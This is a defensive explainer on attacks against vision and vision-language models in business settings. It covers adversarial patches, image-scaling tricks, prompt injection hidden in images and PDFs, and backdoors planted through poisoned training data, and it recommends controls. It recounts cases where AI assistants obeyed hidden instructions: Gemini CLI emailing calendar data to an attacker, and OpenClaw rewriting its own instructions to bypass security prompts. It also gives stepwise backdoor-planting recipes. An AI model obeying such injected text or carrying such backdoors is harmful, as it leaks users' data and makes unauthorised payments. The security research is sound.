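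Wang and colleagues suggest that memory explains part of the difference. Three of the four cars stored a sign in memory once they had detected it. When the team showed a sign for one second and then hid it for a minute, these cars still responded to it as they drove past. A hiding attack on such a car has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while an appearing attack has to work only once. If there are ten such moments, each independent, a patch with a 90 per cent chance of hiding the sign at each moment hides it throughout in only about 35 per cent of approaches. A fake sign with a 10 per cent chance of being detected at each moment is detected at least once in about 65 per cent of approaches.

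But memory can't fully explain the results, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that failed had it. Differences in training data, resolution or image processing probably also matter. The study covers only one place and one kind of weather, and the team had to rebuild the attacks because the original code was not public.

Business systems differ from cars in ways that help both attackers and defenders. A dock camera never moves, so a thief can design a patch for one distance and angle. If the operator uses a free detector unchanged, the thief can design the patch using the same model. But the dock's rule also combines frames, which makes it harder for the thief to stay hidden for a whole crossing.

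### What criminals have done

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) compares academic attacks with three case studies from industry. One concerned a deployed phishing detector that examines images of web pages for signs of imitation, such as a bank's logo on an unrelated site. The team collected 100 pages that had evaded the detector. Most used crude methods, and the researchers concluded that real attackers don't compute gradients.

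In *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML?* (2023), Robust Intelligence summarises research on phishing and lists 11 tactics that phishers use against image-based phishing detectors. For example, a phisher can change the lettering of a logo enough that the detector no longer matches it, while a hurried customer still recognises it. The edit takes a minute in an image editor and requires no knowledge of the model.

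Phishers can also evade even a robust image model by keeping it from receiving the malicious page. One method is cloaking, in which a site shows its real content to victims and something harmless to automated scanners. *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, by Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, examines messages that employees at five companies reported over ten months, all of which had passed every security filter. The researchers had to build their own analysis system to overcome cloaking.

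Researchers have also attacked deployed systems. Miao (2023) tested the phishing detector in Google's Chrome browser, which uses two classifiers, and found that an older evasion technique still defeated one of them. Such tests show that an attack is possible but not that criminals use it. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews publicly documented "real-world" attacks on machine learning, most of them from a catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE. In some cases, academics were testing production systems without malice, so it is unclear who would want to carry out the same attack for gain.

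Later papers repeat the finding about gradients without adding much to it. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) both cite Apruzzese's work and are about network traffic instead of images, so they should not count as further confirmations.

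The lack of known cases is also weaker evidence that attacks are rare for cameras than for phishing. Security companies collect millions of phishing pages and can examine how each one works. If a man in a patterned jacket steals a pallet from a warehouse, the warehouse may have a recording of him but no detection in the log, and few investigators would test whether the jacket caused the miss. Still, crude methods are easier and often good enough, so a thief who can tilt the camera or walk behind a stack of boxes has little reason to print a patch.

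### Testing a defence against someone who knows about it

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the defence and designs the attack to defeat it. Unless a new defence is tested against adaptive attacks, a good result may only mean that existing attacks don't suit it.

Attackers can get around defensive distillation, an early method of training models to resist perturbations. Chattopadhyay and colleagues repeat its developers' claim that it cut the success rate of attacks on one model from 95 per cent to less than 0.5 per cent. They also report that it shrank the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰. Gradients that small make a standard attack fail, but they still contain the directions in which to change the pixels, and an attacker who knows about the defence can rescale the calculation to recover them.

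RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, tests every entry with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of white-box and black-box attacks. The late-2020 ranking in *RobustBench: a standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* includes four proposed defences whose accuracy fell below 2 per cent under this test. Developers can tune a defence to pass a fixed test, so the paper also invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks. A buyer can ask who attacked a supplier's defence, whether the attackers knew how it worked and how long they had.

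### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds attacks to the lessons. For each training image, the developer uses an iterated attack to find the worst change within a limit, and then adjusts the model to answer correctly on the altered image:

minimise over θ the average of [maximum over |δ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

Training a vision model on attacked images requires recalculating the attack throughout training because the model keeps changing. With ten attack steps per image, this takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. The finished model runs as fast as an ordinary one of the same size.

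RobustBench tests image classifiers mainly on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes such as cats and lorries. It reports robust accuracy, the share of pictures a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range.

| Model | Accuracy on normal pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, published in 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
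| Best in the ranking in late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best in a copy from about 2024 | 93.27% | 71.07% |

The last row comes from *Initial Query*, a page on researcher Nicholas Carlini's website that reproduces part of the ranking, apparently for the same test. Newer models may have scored higher. The loss in ordinary accuracy fell from almost eight percentage points to under two, but the top two models on that page needed 50 million additional synthetic pictures for training. Robust accuracy rose by about 22 points from the 2018 method to the 2020 leader, but by only about five more after that.

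Even at 71 per cent, an attack succeeds on 29 pictures in every 100, and an applicant who can choose which photograph to submit needs only one that works. Business images are also larger than CIFAR-10 pictures, so small changes can add up over more inputs. The figures apply to classifiers attacked with faint changes across the whole picture, so they don't show how well a detector works against a bold printed patch.

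### Finding and removing patches

Patch defences try to locate the pattern and cover it before the detector runs. Zheng and colleagues tested 11 of them against 13 attack methods on 11 object detectors. They produced 94 patches and 94,000 altered images, and designed the patches with full access to the detectors. Nine of the defences remove patches using rules of thumb or learned recognition, and the other two offer mathematical guarantees. For seven of the nine, the table shows average precision (AP) in detecting people when attacks try to hide them from the detector.

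| Defence | How it finds the patch | Average AP | Lowest AP in any test | Against adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30.7 | | |
| NutNet | Generative model finds areas unlike clean images | 76.5 | 55.8 | More vulnerable than DIFFender |
| PAD | Separate model outlines suspicious areas | 76.1 | 41.0 | Largely unaffected |
| NAPGuard | Separate detector trained on patches | 75.9 | 46.9 | Vulnerable |
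| LGS | Smooths areas with abrupt pixel changes | 71.6 | 29.6 | Smoother patches get past it |
| SAC | Separate model outlines patches | 60.9 | 20.6 | Easily bypassed |
| Zmask | Looks for unusually strong activity inside the model | 56.7 | 6.4 | Relatively robust |
| DIFFender | Generative model that works partly at random | 56.2 | 12.0 | Less vulnerable than NutNet |

The best defences recover much of the lost performance, but each has a drawback. PAD needs about 30 seconds per image. An insurer checking a claim photo could wait that long, but the dock's camera delivers 900 frames in that time. PAD also did worse with printed patches than its digital results suggested, because it sometimes misidentified people as patches and removed them, an error that would hide a worker on the dock.

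NutNet is fast and has the highest average, but it loses more when the attacker designs a patch to fool both NutNet and the detector. On the detector YOLOv7, which was already fairly resistant, NutNet slightly lowered AP under attack, from 65.1 to 63.7.

PAD's resistance to adaptive attacks calls for some caution, because Zheng and colleagues attribute it to a large, complex model that makes useful gradients hard to obtain. An attacker might get around that with a substitute model or queries. Zmask may have a sounder basis, because it looks for a property that patches need in order to work. A patch that suppresses this property gets past Zmask but also loses much of its effect on the detector. However, Zmask's average performance is weak, so looking for such a property isn't enough to make a good defence.

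Patches that resemble ordinary pictures, such as a dog or a cartoon on a shirt, are harder for defences to remove but less effective at fooling detectors. One such design left the detectors with an average AP of 73.5, while a conventional noisy patch reduced it to 33.9. Most defences added only a few points against the natural-looking design, and SAC added none. After the researchers retrained SAC on their wider range of patches, its AP against a clothing pattern absent from the training images rose from 4.2 to 71.3. Another defence, Adyolo, improved only from 18.3 to 22.4 against the same pattern, so a buyer can't assume that retraining will protect against new designs.

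A supplier's patch-detection rate is a poor measure of protection. NAPGuard located patches more accurately than any other defence, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet. The business needs to know how many people its vision model finds after the defence has processed the picture, both in pictures with a patch and in those without.

### Defences with a proof

A certified defence has a mathematical proof that no attack within stated limits can change certain results. ObjectSeeker, one of the two in the benchmark, draws lines across the picture and covers one side of each line in turn. It runs the detector on every partly covered copy and combines the resulting boxes. If a small patch is on the person's chest, at least one copy should hide the patch but leave enough of the person visible for detection. The proof holds whatever the pattern looks like, so knowing the defence doesn't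 help an attacker who stays within the limits.

The method requires the operator to assume a maximum number and size of patches, and a thief could exceed either limit. It also runs the detector many times per picture, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of patches it must handle. A dock detector that already needs 80 milliseconds per frame could not keep up.

Zheng and colleagues tested the certified defences ObjectSeeker and DetectorGuard on the detector YOLOv3, with a single patch. Average precision was 32.2 without protection, 69.2 with ObjectSeeker and 68.5 with DetectorGuard. NutNet reached 87.4 but offers no proof. These scores measure performance against one attack and don't show what share of people the proofs cover, which a supplier should state separately.

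### Blurring and compressing the input

Preprocessing changes the picture slightly before the model receives it. Blurring, JPEG compression or using fewer brightness levels may erase a faint perturbation while leaving the subject recognisable. Preprocessing requires no retraining and takes less than a millisecond, which makes it attractive for cameras and other small devices.

Mukta and colleagues tested six such methods, and none reliably repaired the damage. The best method restored the correct answer for 52 per cent of attacked images on ResNet50, a conventional model, but at most 26 per cent on MobileNetV2 and 0.6 per cent on EfficientNetB0, two compact designs common on small devices. These best results came from perturbations of only about an eighth of a brightness step. With larger perturbations, recovery on MobileNetV2 fell below 9 per cent.

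Preprocessing can also make models less accurate on clean images. Reducing the number of brightness levels to 16, the best fix for ResNet50, lowered EfficientNetB0's accuracy on clean images by 43 percentage points. The researchers had to exclude EfficientNetB0's image-quality figures because the model's internal scaling distorted them, so someone should repeat the EfficientNetB0 results before a business relies on the exact numbers.

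These tests used a weak attack, a single FGSM step by someone who didn't know about the preprocessing. Preprocessing that can't repair the damage from this attack is unlikely to cope with a stronger one.

Mukta and colleagues propose using preprocessing to detect attacks instead. The system would run the model on both the original and the processed image and compare the answers. With the EfficientNetB0 model, preprocessing lowered accuracy on clean images by about 23 percentage points on average, but almost never restored the correct answer on attacked ones. The researchers think this difference could reveal an attack.

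The proposal needs more work. Its rule rejects a picture if the model's answers before and after preprocessing differ greatly, but in these tests preprocessing disrupted the answers for clean pictures. Reversing the rule wouldn't solve this, because the model still classified about three-quarters of the clean pictures correctly after preprocessing, and the reversed rule would reject them because their answers hadn't changed. Attacked pictures that remained wrong may also have moved from one wrong answer to another, but the study's recovery rate doesn't show this. The researchers did not measure how many attacks the detector would catch or how many clean pictures it would reject.

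Running the model twice also roughly doubles the processing time, although the blurring itself adds almost none. At the dock, the time per frame would rise from 80 milliseconds to about 160. The weak attack also weakens the case for detection, because an adaptive attacker could search for a picture that gives the same wrong answer before and after blurring.

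## Resizing tricks and instructions hidden in images

Most pipelines shrink an image before the model receives it. An image-scaling attack exploits this step with a file that shows one thing at full size and another after shrinking, so the attacker doesn't need to find a weakness in the model. The shrunken image can also contain written instructions, which a vision-language model may follow.

### How shrinking can swap one picture for another

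Suppose the account service receives a photo of 896 by 896 pixels and its model accepts 224 by 224. The software shrinks the photo fourfold on each side, so each pixel in the small image represents a block of 16 in the large one. The fastest method, nearest-neighbour sampling, copies one pixel from each block and ignores the other 15. An attacker who knows which pixels it copies can give those 50,176 the colours of a different picture. The other 752,640 stay as they were, so a person still sees the original photo, perhaps with some fine speckling.

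Area scaling averages all 16 pixels instead. Changing one of them from white to black darkens the result by only a sixteenth, or about 16 of the 255 brightness steps. To get a black pixel in the small image, the attacker has to blacken the whole block in the large one, where a person would notice.

Bilinear and bicubic scaling, two other common methods, blend a few pixels around each sampling point and give the nearest ones the most weight. Without anti-aliasing, both methods still skip much of a large image. Anti-aliasing widens the area they blend as the image shrinks further.

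The attack appeared in a preprint, *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017), and became widely known through Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, who automated it. They search for the smallest change Δ to an innocent picture S that makes the shrunken result match a target picture T:

minimise ‖Δ‖² so that |scale(S + Δ) − T| ≤ ε at every pixel

Here ε is the largest mismatch the attacker will accept. Resizing is simple arithmetic with fixed weights, so a computer can solve the problem without any information about the model. The attacker needs to know only the resizing method and the final size. Software libraries offer few methods, and an attacker can work out which one a service uses by sending it test images.

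Xiao and colleagues made a picture that looked like a sheep to people, but Baidu's image-recognition service labelled it "Grey Wolf" with a score of 0.94. The same attack also worked on services from Microsoft, Alibaba and Tencent. Retraining the model would not have helped, because it had correctly recognised the wolf in the resized image. An employee who opened the original file afterwards would see a sheep and probably conclude that the model had made a mistake.

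In *Adversarial Preprocessing*, Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020) traced the problem to this unequal treatment of pixels and found it in three popular imaging libraries. Their defence cleans up the influential pixels before the software shrinks the image. They report that the defence also worked against attackers who knew about it.

Like faint perturbations, image-scaling attacks threaten the account service more than the dock, because they require control of exact pixel values.

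### The Trail of Bits demonstration

In August 2025, security researchers used image scaling to give AI assistants hidden instructions. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* describes a picture with large dark areas that looked harmless at full size. When the picture was shrunk, part of the dark background turned red, making black lettering visible.

The researchers gave the picture to Gemini CLI, a version of Google's AI assistant that people use by typing commands. They had connected the assistant to Zapier, a service that lets software operate other applications. The assistant followed the hidden instructions and sent data from the user's Google Calendar to an attacker's email address.

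The image-scaling attack also worked on Vertex AI Studio, Gemini's website and programming interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and the AI product Genspark. Trail of Bits describes the calendar theft only for Gemini CLI. The attack was harder to notice in Vertex AI Studio, which displayed the full-size picture while the model received the small one.

The theft depended on three conditions:

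- Shrinking revealed text that the user couldn't see.
- The model treated that text as an instruction.
- The assistant could send data without asking, because the default Zapier configuration approved every tool call automatically.

The user might have noticed the text if the system had shown a preview of the small image. The user could also have stopped the theft, even after the model had followed the instructions, if the system had asked for confirmation before sending the email. Hidden text is less necessary in an attack on an automated business system, because often nobody looks at the incoming images and an attacker can write in ordinary black letters.

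In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) adjusted each picture in response to the model's answers. They report that 84.5 per cent of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded, compared with 32.1 per cent for pictures that weren't adjusted this way.

In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) hid lettering in 300 generated scenes with busy textures, such as foliage and woven fabric. An attack counted as successful if a model didn't report the text at 512 by 512 pixels but did after the image was shrunk. Across four commercial models, the average success rate was 58.75 per cent at 64 by 64 pixels, but 6.85 per cent at 224 by 224 and 5.6 per cent at 336 by 336. Most business systems use images at least that large.

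Even when AI systems read the text, they usually didn't act on it. When Zhao and colleagues put the pictures on web pages, two AI agents took a relevant harmful action in about 4 per cent of cases, roughly two percentage points more than in the baseline tests.

### Why a model may obey text in a picture

Prompt injection is text placed in content a model processes, which the model follows as an instruction. Conventional software can keep commands and data apart, so a database program can store a customer's name without running it as a command. But a vision-language model converts the business's instructions and the customer's image into one sequence of numbers and produces its answer from the whole sequence. Training can teach the model to give some parts of the sequence more authority, but nothing in this process prevents words in the image from affecting what the model does.

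Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, measured how strong this learned preference is. They gave six models a typed instruction and a conflicting one in an image, such as to write about a cat in one and a dog in the other. When given only one instruction, typed or in an image, each model followed it almost every time. When the two conflicted, the models were between two and 300 times as likely to follow the typed one.

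The researchers attribute this to training, because developers mostly teach models to follow typed instructions. When the researchers trained three models on harmless instructions shown as images, the success rate of attacks delivered through images rose by 13 to 19 percentage points. A supplier could accidentally weaken a model's resistance in the same way, for instance while teaching it to operate software from screenshots.

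Almost any picture with writing in it can carry an injection. A fraudster can add a line to an invoice, a refund receipt or a parcel label. An attacker can also hide instructions in a PDF, for example as white text on a white page. Many systems extract the text and discard the page layout, so the hidden words look like any others. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark of hidden instructions in PDFs, points out that the layout may hold the only evidence that a passage is suspicious.

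*CHAI* (2025) tested printed instructions on vision-language models that chose landing sites for drones, made driving decisions and tracked objects. The attacks succeeded in up to 93 per cent of cases, and printed signs also affected a real robotic vehicle. The dock's detector can't follow written instructions because it only outputs boxes and scores, but a vision-language model could if the operator installed one instead.

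False information in an image can do as much harm as a hidden command. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (2026), Zhang, Qadir and colleagues added misleading text to 100 surgical video clips and tested four models on eight tasks. They included a message that the system had detected no bleeding when bleeding was visible. An attacker could add such text by compromising the link between the camera and the model.

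When text was on screen throughout the clip, the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 74 to 22 per cent, and that of the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 80 to 50 per cent. In the bleeding test, asking the models to reason step by step helped one model but made another worse. That test used only ten clips with bleeding, so the differences are uncertain.

### How often current attacks succeed

*Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment for invoices. The researchers gave models 100 document images, each with an ordinary question about its contents, and added one line of text at the top. The line was meant to make the model call a tool of the attacker's choice, such as one that pays a bill.

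The system's instructions allowed the tool only when the user's request explicitly required it. An attack counted only if the model called the right tool with exactly the right details. Another AI model revised the line after each failure, for up to 1,600 attempts per document. The table shows how often the attack succeeded, including in later tests where the researchers changed the lettering or added a defence.

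| Version of the attack | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction, not refined | 0% | 9% | 18% |
| Refined line | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Refined line in very small lettering | 7% | 5% | 76% |
| Refined line at the lowest contrast tested | 0% | 0% | 77% |
| Refined line, but the model is told to treat text in images as data | 11% | 36% | 14% |
| Refined line, but the software halves the resolution and restores the size | 25% | 4% | 57% |
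| Refined line, but the model also gets the extracted text, marked as untrusted | 6% | 21% | 5% |

Faint text worked well only on Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the other two models, the attacker needed text that a person looking at the image would notice. None of the defences brought the attacks' success rate close to zero on all three models. The researchers did not refine the attacks to defeat the defences, so an attacker who did might succeed more often.

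An attacker could make those attempts through his own account with the model's supplier, where the business can't see them, and then use the refined line against the business. When Chen and colleagues moved a refined line to a different document with a different question, it still worked in 30 per cent of cases on GPT-5.5 and 56 per cent on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

*Render Before Reading* reports lower attack success rates for two of the same models. In its main test, Zhang and colleagues combined four document tasks with 14 harmful goals and delivered seven ready-made attacks as images. No attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, but 55.4 per cent succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 64.3 per cent against Grok 4.3.

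They then pooled attacks from two automated methods with those from 144 hours of work by human experts, and tried them on banking tasks. At least one attack succeeded in 11.9 per cent of cases on Claude Opus 4.7 and 16.7 per cent on GPT-5.5. These rates may be lower than those in *Repeat-After-Me* partly because the attackers controlled only the words, while the defender turned them into a plain image. A supplier's claim that its model blocked every attack in a fixed list is therefore weak evidence that the model would withstand a persistent attacker.

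Newer models aren't consistently better at resisting instructions in images. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than its predecessor in the surgical tests, but the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed text in images far more often than its competitors did. A business should test the exact model and version it plans to use, and repeat the test when the supplier changes it.

### An invoice that asks to be marked as approved

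Suppose a company receives invoices by email as scanned images. One is for €9,800 and has small print at the bottom with instructions for automated systems to mark it as approved and pay it today.

In one possible design, a vision-language model reads each invoice and has tools to look up suppliers, mark invoices as approved and send payments. The model receives the company's instructions and the scan together. If it follows the instructions in the scan's small print, it calls the approval tool and then the payment tool, using the amount and bank account on the scan. The payment system sends the money because the request is correctly formatted and comes from a program with permission to pay. The company's records show an approved invoice, and nothing looks wrong unless someone opens the scan.

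In a safer design, the model has no tools and can only fill in six fields: supplier, invoice number, date, currency, amount and bank account. There is no field for approval, so the model can't approve the invoice even if it follows the small print. Ordinary code then checks that the amount is a number, looks for a matching purchase order and compares the bank account with the one on file. It finds no purchase order, so it sends the invoice to an employee.

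The attacker can still partly influence the safer system. The small print might make the model report €980 as €9,800 or give a different account number, and either value would fit its field. The checks can catch this because they use purchase orders and supplier records that the sender of the invoice can't edit. A free-text "comments" field would bring back the original problem if the company passed it to another model that can make payments.

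### Controls that reduce the chance of success

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, and showing users the image that the model receives. The account service can't reasonably refuse every large phone photo, but it can shrink each photo once and give the same small copy to the model and to the employee who reviews the case. It should save both the original and the small copy with the decision, which won't stop an attack but will show what the model received.

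A cloud model may shrink images again after they leave the business. To keep the log accurate, the business should send images that are already within the supplier's size limit.

Anti-aliased resizing takes little computation and removes most of the control an attacker gains by changing a few pixels. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) discusses area scaling as a preventive defence of this kind. But Trail of Bits warns against relying on the choice of resizing method, and Zhao and colleagues' results support that warning. Area scaling reduced the success rate of their textured pictures only from 68 to 67 per cent, probably because the hidden lettering consists of broad shapes that survive averaging.

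Zhao and colleagues had more success with ScaleGuard, which compares the model's reading of the full image with its readings of nine smaller versions. It rejects the image if text appears consistently in the smaller versions but not in the full image. This cut the attack success rate from 61.4 to 24.3 per cent, and from 42.5 to 15 per cent when the attacker had adapted to it. ScaleGuard wrongly rejected none of the 110 clean images in the two tests, but it needs ten readings per image, which is too slow for live video. It also doesn't help against text visible at every size.

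For PDF invoices, the company can give the model a picture of each page instead of the extracted text. White text on a white page is then as invisible to the model as it is to a person. Turning untrusted text into images also makes many models less likely to follow instructions in it. In *Render Before Reading*, this reduced the success rate of ready-made attacks on GPT-5.4 mini from 75 per cent to zero. However, the pooled attacks still succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in 97.8 per cent of cases, and the method offers no protection when the invoice is already an image.

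Telling a model to ignore text in images takes little effort and is worth doing, but it can't protect a payment system on its own, because a fraudster can keep sending invoices until one gets through.

### Controls that limit the damage

In the safer invoice system, the component that reads untrusted images can't take actions, and the component that acts receives only checked values in fixed fields. *Render Before Reading* notes that controls outside the model can offer stronger guarantees, sometimes with a mathematical proof, but take considerable work to build and integrate. Separating reading from acting is fairly easy for invoices, because the company knows in advance which fields it needs, but harder for a general assistant that has to decide what to do from a document's contents.

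The reading component also shouldn't hold information it doesn't need. In another test, Chen and colleagues put invented personal details in the system's instructions and told the models not to reveal them. Text in an image got each of the three commercial models to reveal the requested detail in at least 90 per cent of cases. If the account service included one applicant's details in the model's instructions while processing another's document, an attacker could obtain them without any tool call.

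When a system must act on what it reads, a person should confirm consequential actions. Trail of Bits advises that text in an image should never start a sensitive tool call without the user's explicit approval. The confirmation screen should take its details from the pending action and the company's records rather than from the model's summary, which an injected instruction could also change. A message such as "Pay €9,800 to an account this supplier has never used" gives an employee a reason to stop. Someone who has to confirm 200 routine payments a day will soon approve them without reading, so the company should reserve confirmation for large sums, new accounts and other unusual cases.

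Ordinary code that the model can't change has to enforce the confirmation. Chen and colleagues tested this weakness on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant they had connected to the chat service Discord. When they sent it a prepared image and a text message, it overwrote a file containing its standing instructions. The new instructions let a later message bypass the security prompts and run a malicious script.

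## Poisoned training data and backdoored models

An instruction hidden in an image usually works only while the model is processing that image. An attacker who can change what the model learns has a more lasting effect, because the fault is in the model itself and appears wherever the business installs it.

Zhang and colleagues describe data poisoning as the deliberate manipulation of training data to skew a model's results. Poisoning can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the image. An attacker who plants a backdoor creates a new weakness and can choose almost any object as the trigger, whereas one who prints an adversarial patch has to calculate a pattern that exploits a weakness the model already has.

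### Planting a backdoor in the dock's detector

Suppose the dock's operator pays an outside firm to draw boxes around the people in 20,000 training images, and a thief has an accomplice at that firm.

1. The thief chooses a trigger, such as an orange sticker worn on the chest.
2. The accomplice adds the sticker to the people in 300 of the images (1.5 per cent) and deletes the boxes around them. The other 19,700 images keep their correct boxes.
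3. The operator trains the detector as usual. It learns to put a box around a person, but to treat a person with the sticker as background.
4. At the dock, the detector reports ordinary workers and the belt stops for them. When the thief arrives wearing the sticker, the detector returns no "person" box, and the log shows an empty floor.

The training process adjusts the model's weights, θ, to make the sum of two terms as small as possible:

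minimise over θ: Σ L(f(x), y) over clean images + λ · Σ L(f(T(x)), y*) over poisoned images

Here f is the detector, L is again the loss, T adds the trigger to an image, y is the correct label and y* is the false one. λ sets how much the poisoned images count. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks on vision-language models, points out that λ stays at 1 for an attacker who supplies only data. The accomplice supplies only data, so he can give the second term more weight only by poisoning more images. An attacker who runs the training can change the formula itself.

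### Why an accuracy test misses the fault

The operator's accuracy test measures the first term, where a backdoored model does well. If no test image contains the sticker, the test doesn't measure the second term.

Taking the test images from the same labelled collection makes the problem worse. If the operator sets aside 2,000 of the 20,000 images at random, about 30 will have the sticker and a missing box. On those images, the test counts a backdoored detector as correct when it ignores the unlabelled people and a sound detector as wrong when it finds them.

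An average score can hide a backdoor even when the test labels are correct. In *CIS-BA*, Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor by changing only the labels, as a dishonest labelling firm could do. Their trigger was a person holding an umbrella overhead, a scene already present in 1,779 of the 118,287 training images (1.5 per cent). They deleted the person's label from those images and trained two versions of the YOLO detector.

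On 5,000 clean test images, the older version's average precision fell only from 68.86 to 68.62, and the newer version's rose from 67.74 to 67.83. If umbrellas were as common in the test images as in the training images, about 75 of the test images contained the trigger, too few to change the average much.

### Everyday objects as triggers

The idea dates from 2017, when Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg published *BadNets*. They trained a traffic-sign model that worked normally except when a stop sign had a particular sticker on it, which made the model classify it as a speed-limit sign. *Dangerous Cloaking* (2022) used a shop-bought blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear, ordered online. The researchers photographed volunteers and labelled everyone except the person in that shirt. They wanted the detector to overlook the wearer only when the colour and the bear appeared together, so that other blue shirts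 would have no effect.

Zhao and colleagues tested their umbrella trigger on real video, at distances of up to 17 metres and in light ranging from indoor lamps to strong sun. The two detectors missed the person in about 99 per cent of frames, and in about 95 per cent when the umbrella's position varied. When the umbrella was not in the trigger position, the backdoor hid the person in only 0.5 per cent of frames on one detector and 1.6 per cent on the other. The videos with varied positions featured only two people and two umbrellas, so the results need repeating on a wider range of scenes.

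Small triggers are less dependable. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) tested a patch that sat in the same place in every poisoned image. It hid objects 96.7 per cent of the time when it appeared in that place, but only 16.2 per cent on average across the whole image. In another test, a patch 50 pixels wide made the detector mislabel objects in 87 per cent of cases. The rate fell below 10 per cent when the patch shrank to 10 pixels, as it would if the person wearing it stood further from the camera.

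To get around this, Liu and colleagues photographed a mug from many angles and pasted it into training images at different sizes and positions. They poisoned 70 per cent of the images to make objects disappear. The operator would notice that much tampering in its own training data, but not if it downloaded a finished model from someone else.

Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (*BadDet+*, 2026) doubt that poisoned data alone can reliably hide objects from a detector. When they put a small blue square on objects in the training images and deleted those objects' bounding boxes, two detectors missed only 35 and 40 per cent of the marked objects, although a third missed 97 per cent. They then took control of the training as well, adding a penalty whenever the model still confidently recognised a marked object, and all three detectors missed at least 97 per cent. On photographs of real traffic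 signs with the square attached, this second method worked in about 60 to 85 per cent of cases.

The umbrella attack worked even though the attackers did not control the training, perhaps because an umbrella is much larger than Dunnett and colleagues' square, which was at most 24 pixels wide. The two teams also used mostly different detectors. An operator should not assume that a labelling firm is harmless just because it never handles the model.

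### How many poisoned images an attacker needs

*Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) tested an attack triggered by a clothing pattern and measured how its success rate varied with the share of images poisoned. The attack worked 57.5 per cent of the time with 1 per cent of the images poisoned, 78.3 per cent with 2 per cent and 85 per cent with 5 per cent. Poisoning half the images raised the success rate only to 90 per cent. Poisoning 2 per cent of the dock's collection would mean altering 400 images.

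For vision-language models, the kind of trigger matters more. *BackdoorVLM* tested two open models with about 1 per cent of the training examples poisoned. A trigger in the typed text made both models refuse to answer almost every time. A small patch in the image never caused a refusal in one model and caused one in 5 per cent of cases in the other. When the researchers poisoned 5 per cent of the examples, the patch worked nearly every time. A fraudster who applies to the account service controls the picture but not the company's typed instructions, so the image results better indicate his chances of success.

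### Backdoors in downloaded models

Instead of training a vision model from scratch, most businesses download a base model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own images. Fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor in the base model. In *BadNets*, the trigger still cut the sign model's accuracy by 25 per cent on average after the model was retrained for another task.

In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) designed a backdoor to survive fine-tuning in vision-language-action models, which use images and instructions to control a robot. They found that fine-tuning changes the parts of a model that process images and language 100 to 1,000 times less than the part that produces movements. They then planted the backdoor only in the stable parts and fine-tuned the model on clean data, as a customer would.

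In simulation, the backdoor still succeeded in 95.3 per cent of cases after fine-tuning. The rate was 42.2 per cent when the researchers spread the backdoor over the whole model, and 10.8 per cent when they put it in the parts that change most. The rate for a simple *BadNets*-style backdoor dropped to 7.8 per cent, so fine-tuning does remove some crude attacks.

The researchers also tested a real robot arm, with a blue mug as the trigger. The backdoored model completed 28.3 per cent of its tasks without the mug in view and about 5 per cent with it. They report this as a 79.8 per cent attack success rate, but an unaltered model completed only 29.3 per cent of the tasks, so the physical test is weaker evidence than the simulations. The finding may still matter for the dock, because businesses often freeze a detector's early layers during fine-tuning to save time, and fine-tuning can't remove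 a backdoor from frozen layers.

### Where poisoned data enters a business

An attacker needs the least access to a business when poisoning images that it scrapes. *CBV* (2026) assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's model and publishes a poisoned dataset in a public repository, with images that look natural to anyone who inspects them. The attacker can't choose who downloads it, so this method suits someone who wants to affect many businesses more than a thief targeting one warehouse.

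A labelling firm receives the business's own images, so a dishonest employee there can choose a trigger that suits the site. The supplier of a base model has the most control because it chooses the data, the training method and the final weights. It can plant any kind of backdoor, including one that slows the detector.

Customers also supply training data when a business keeps their uploads. They normally can't choose the labels, but may be able to influence them if the business labels images automatically.

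### Retraining on the system's own decisions

Suppose the account service retrains its forgery detector every month and labels each approved document "genuine". It approves documents that score at least 0.7 for genuineness. A fraudster submits 1,000 forged cards from the same printer. Most score about 0.6 and fail, but 20 score slightly above 0.7 and pass.

Those 20 cards become examples of genuine documents. The retrained model gives higher scores to cards with the same print texture, so a forgery that would have scored 0.65 may now pass. If 60 pass the next month, the following model learns from those too. The detector gets steadily worse at recognising this printer's work, while its accuracy on other documents hardly changes. The fraudster needs no access to the training system and may not know that he is poisoning it.

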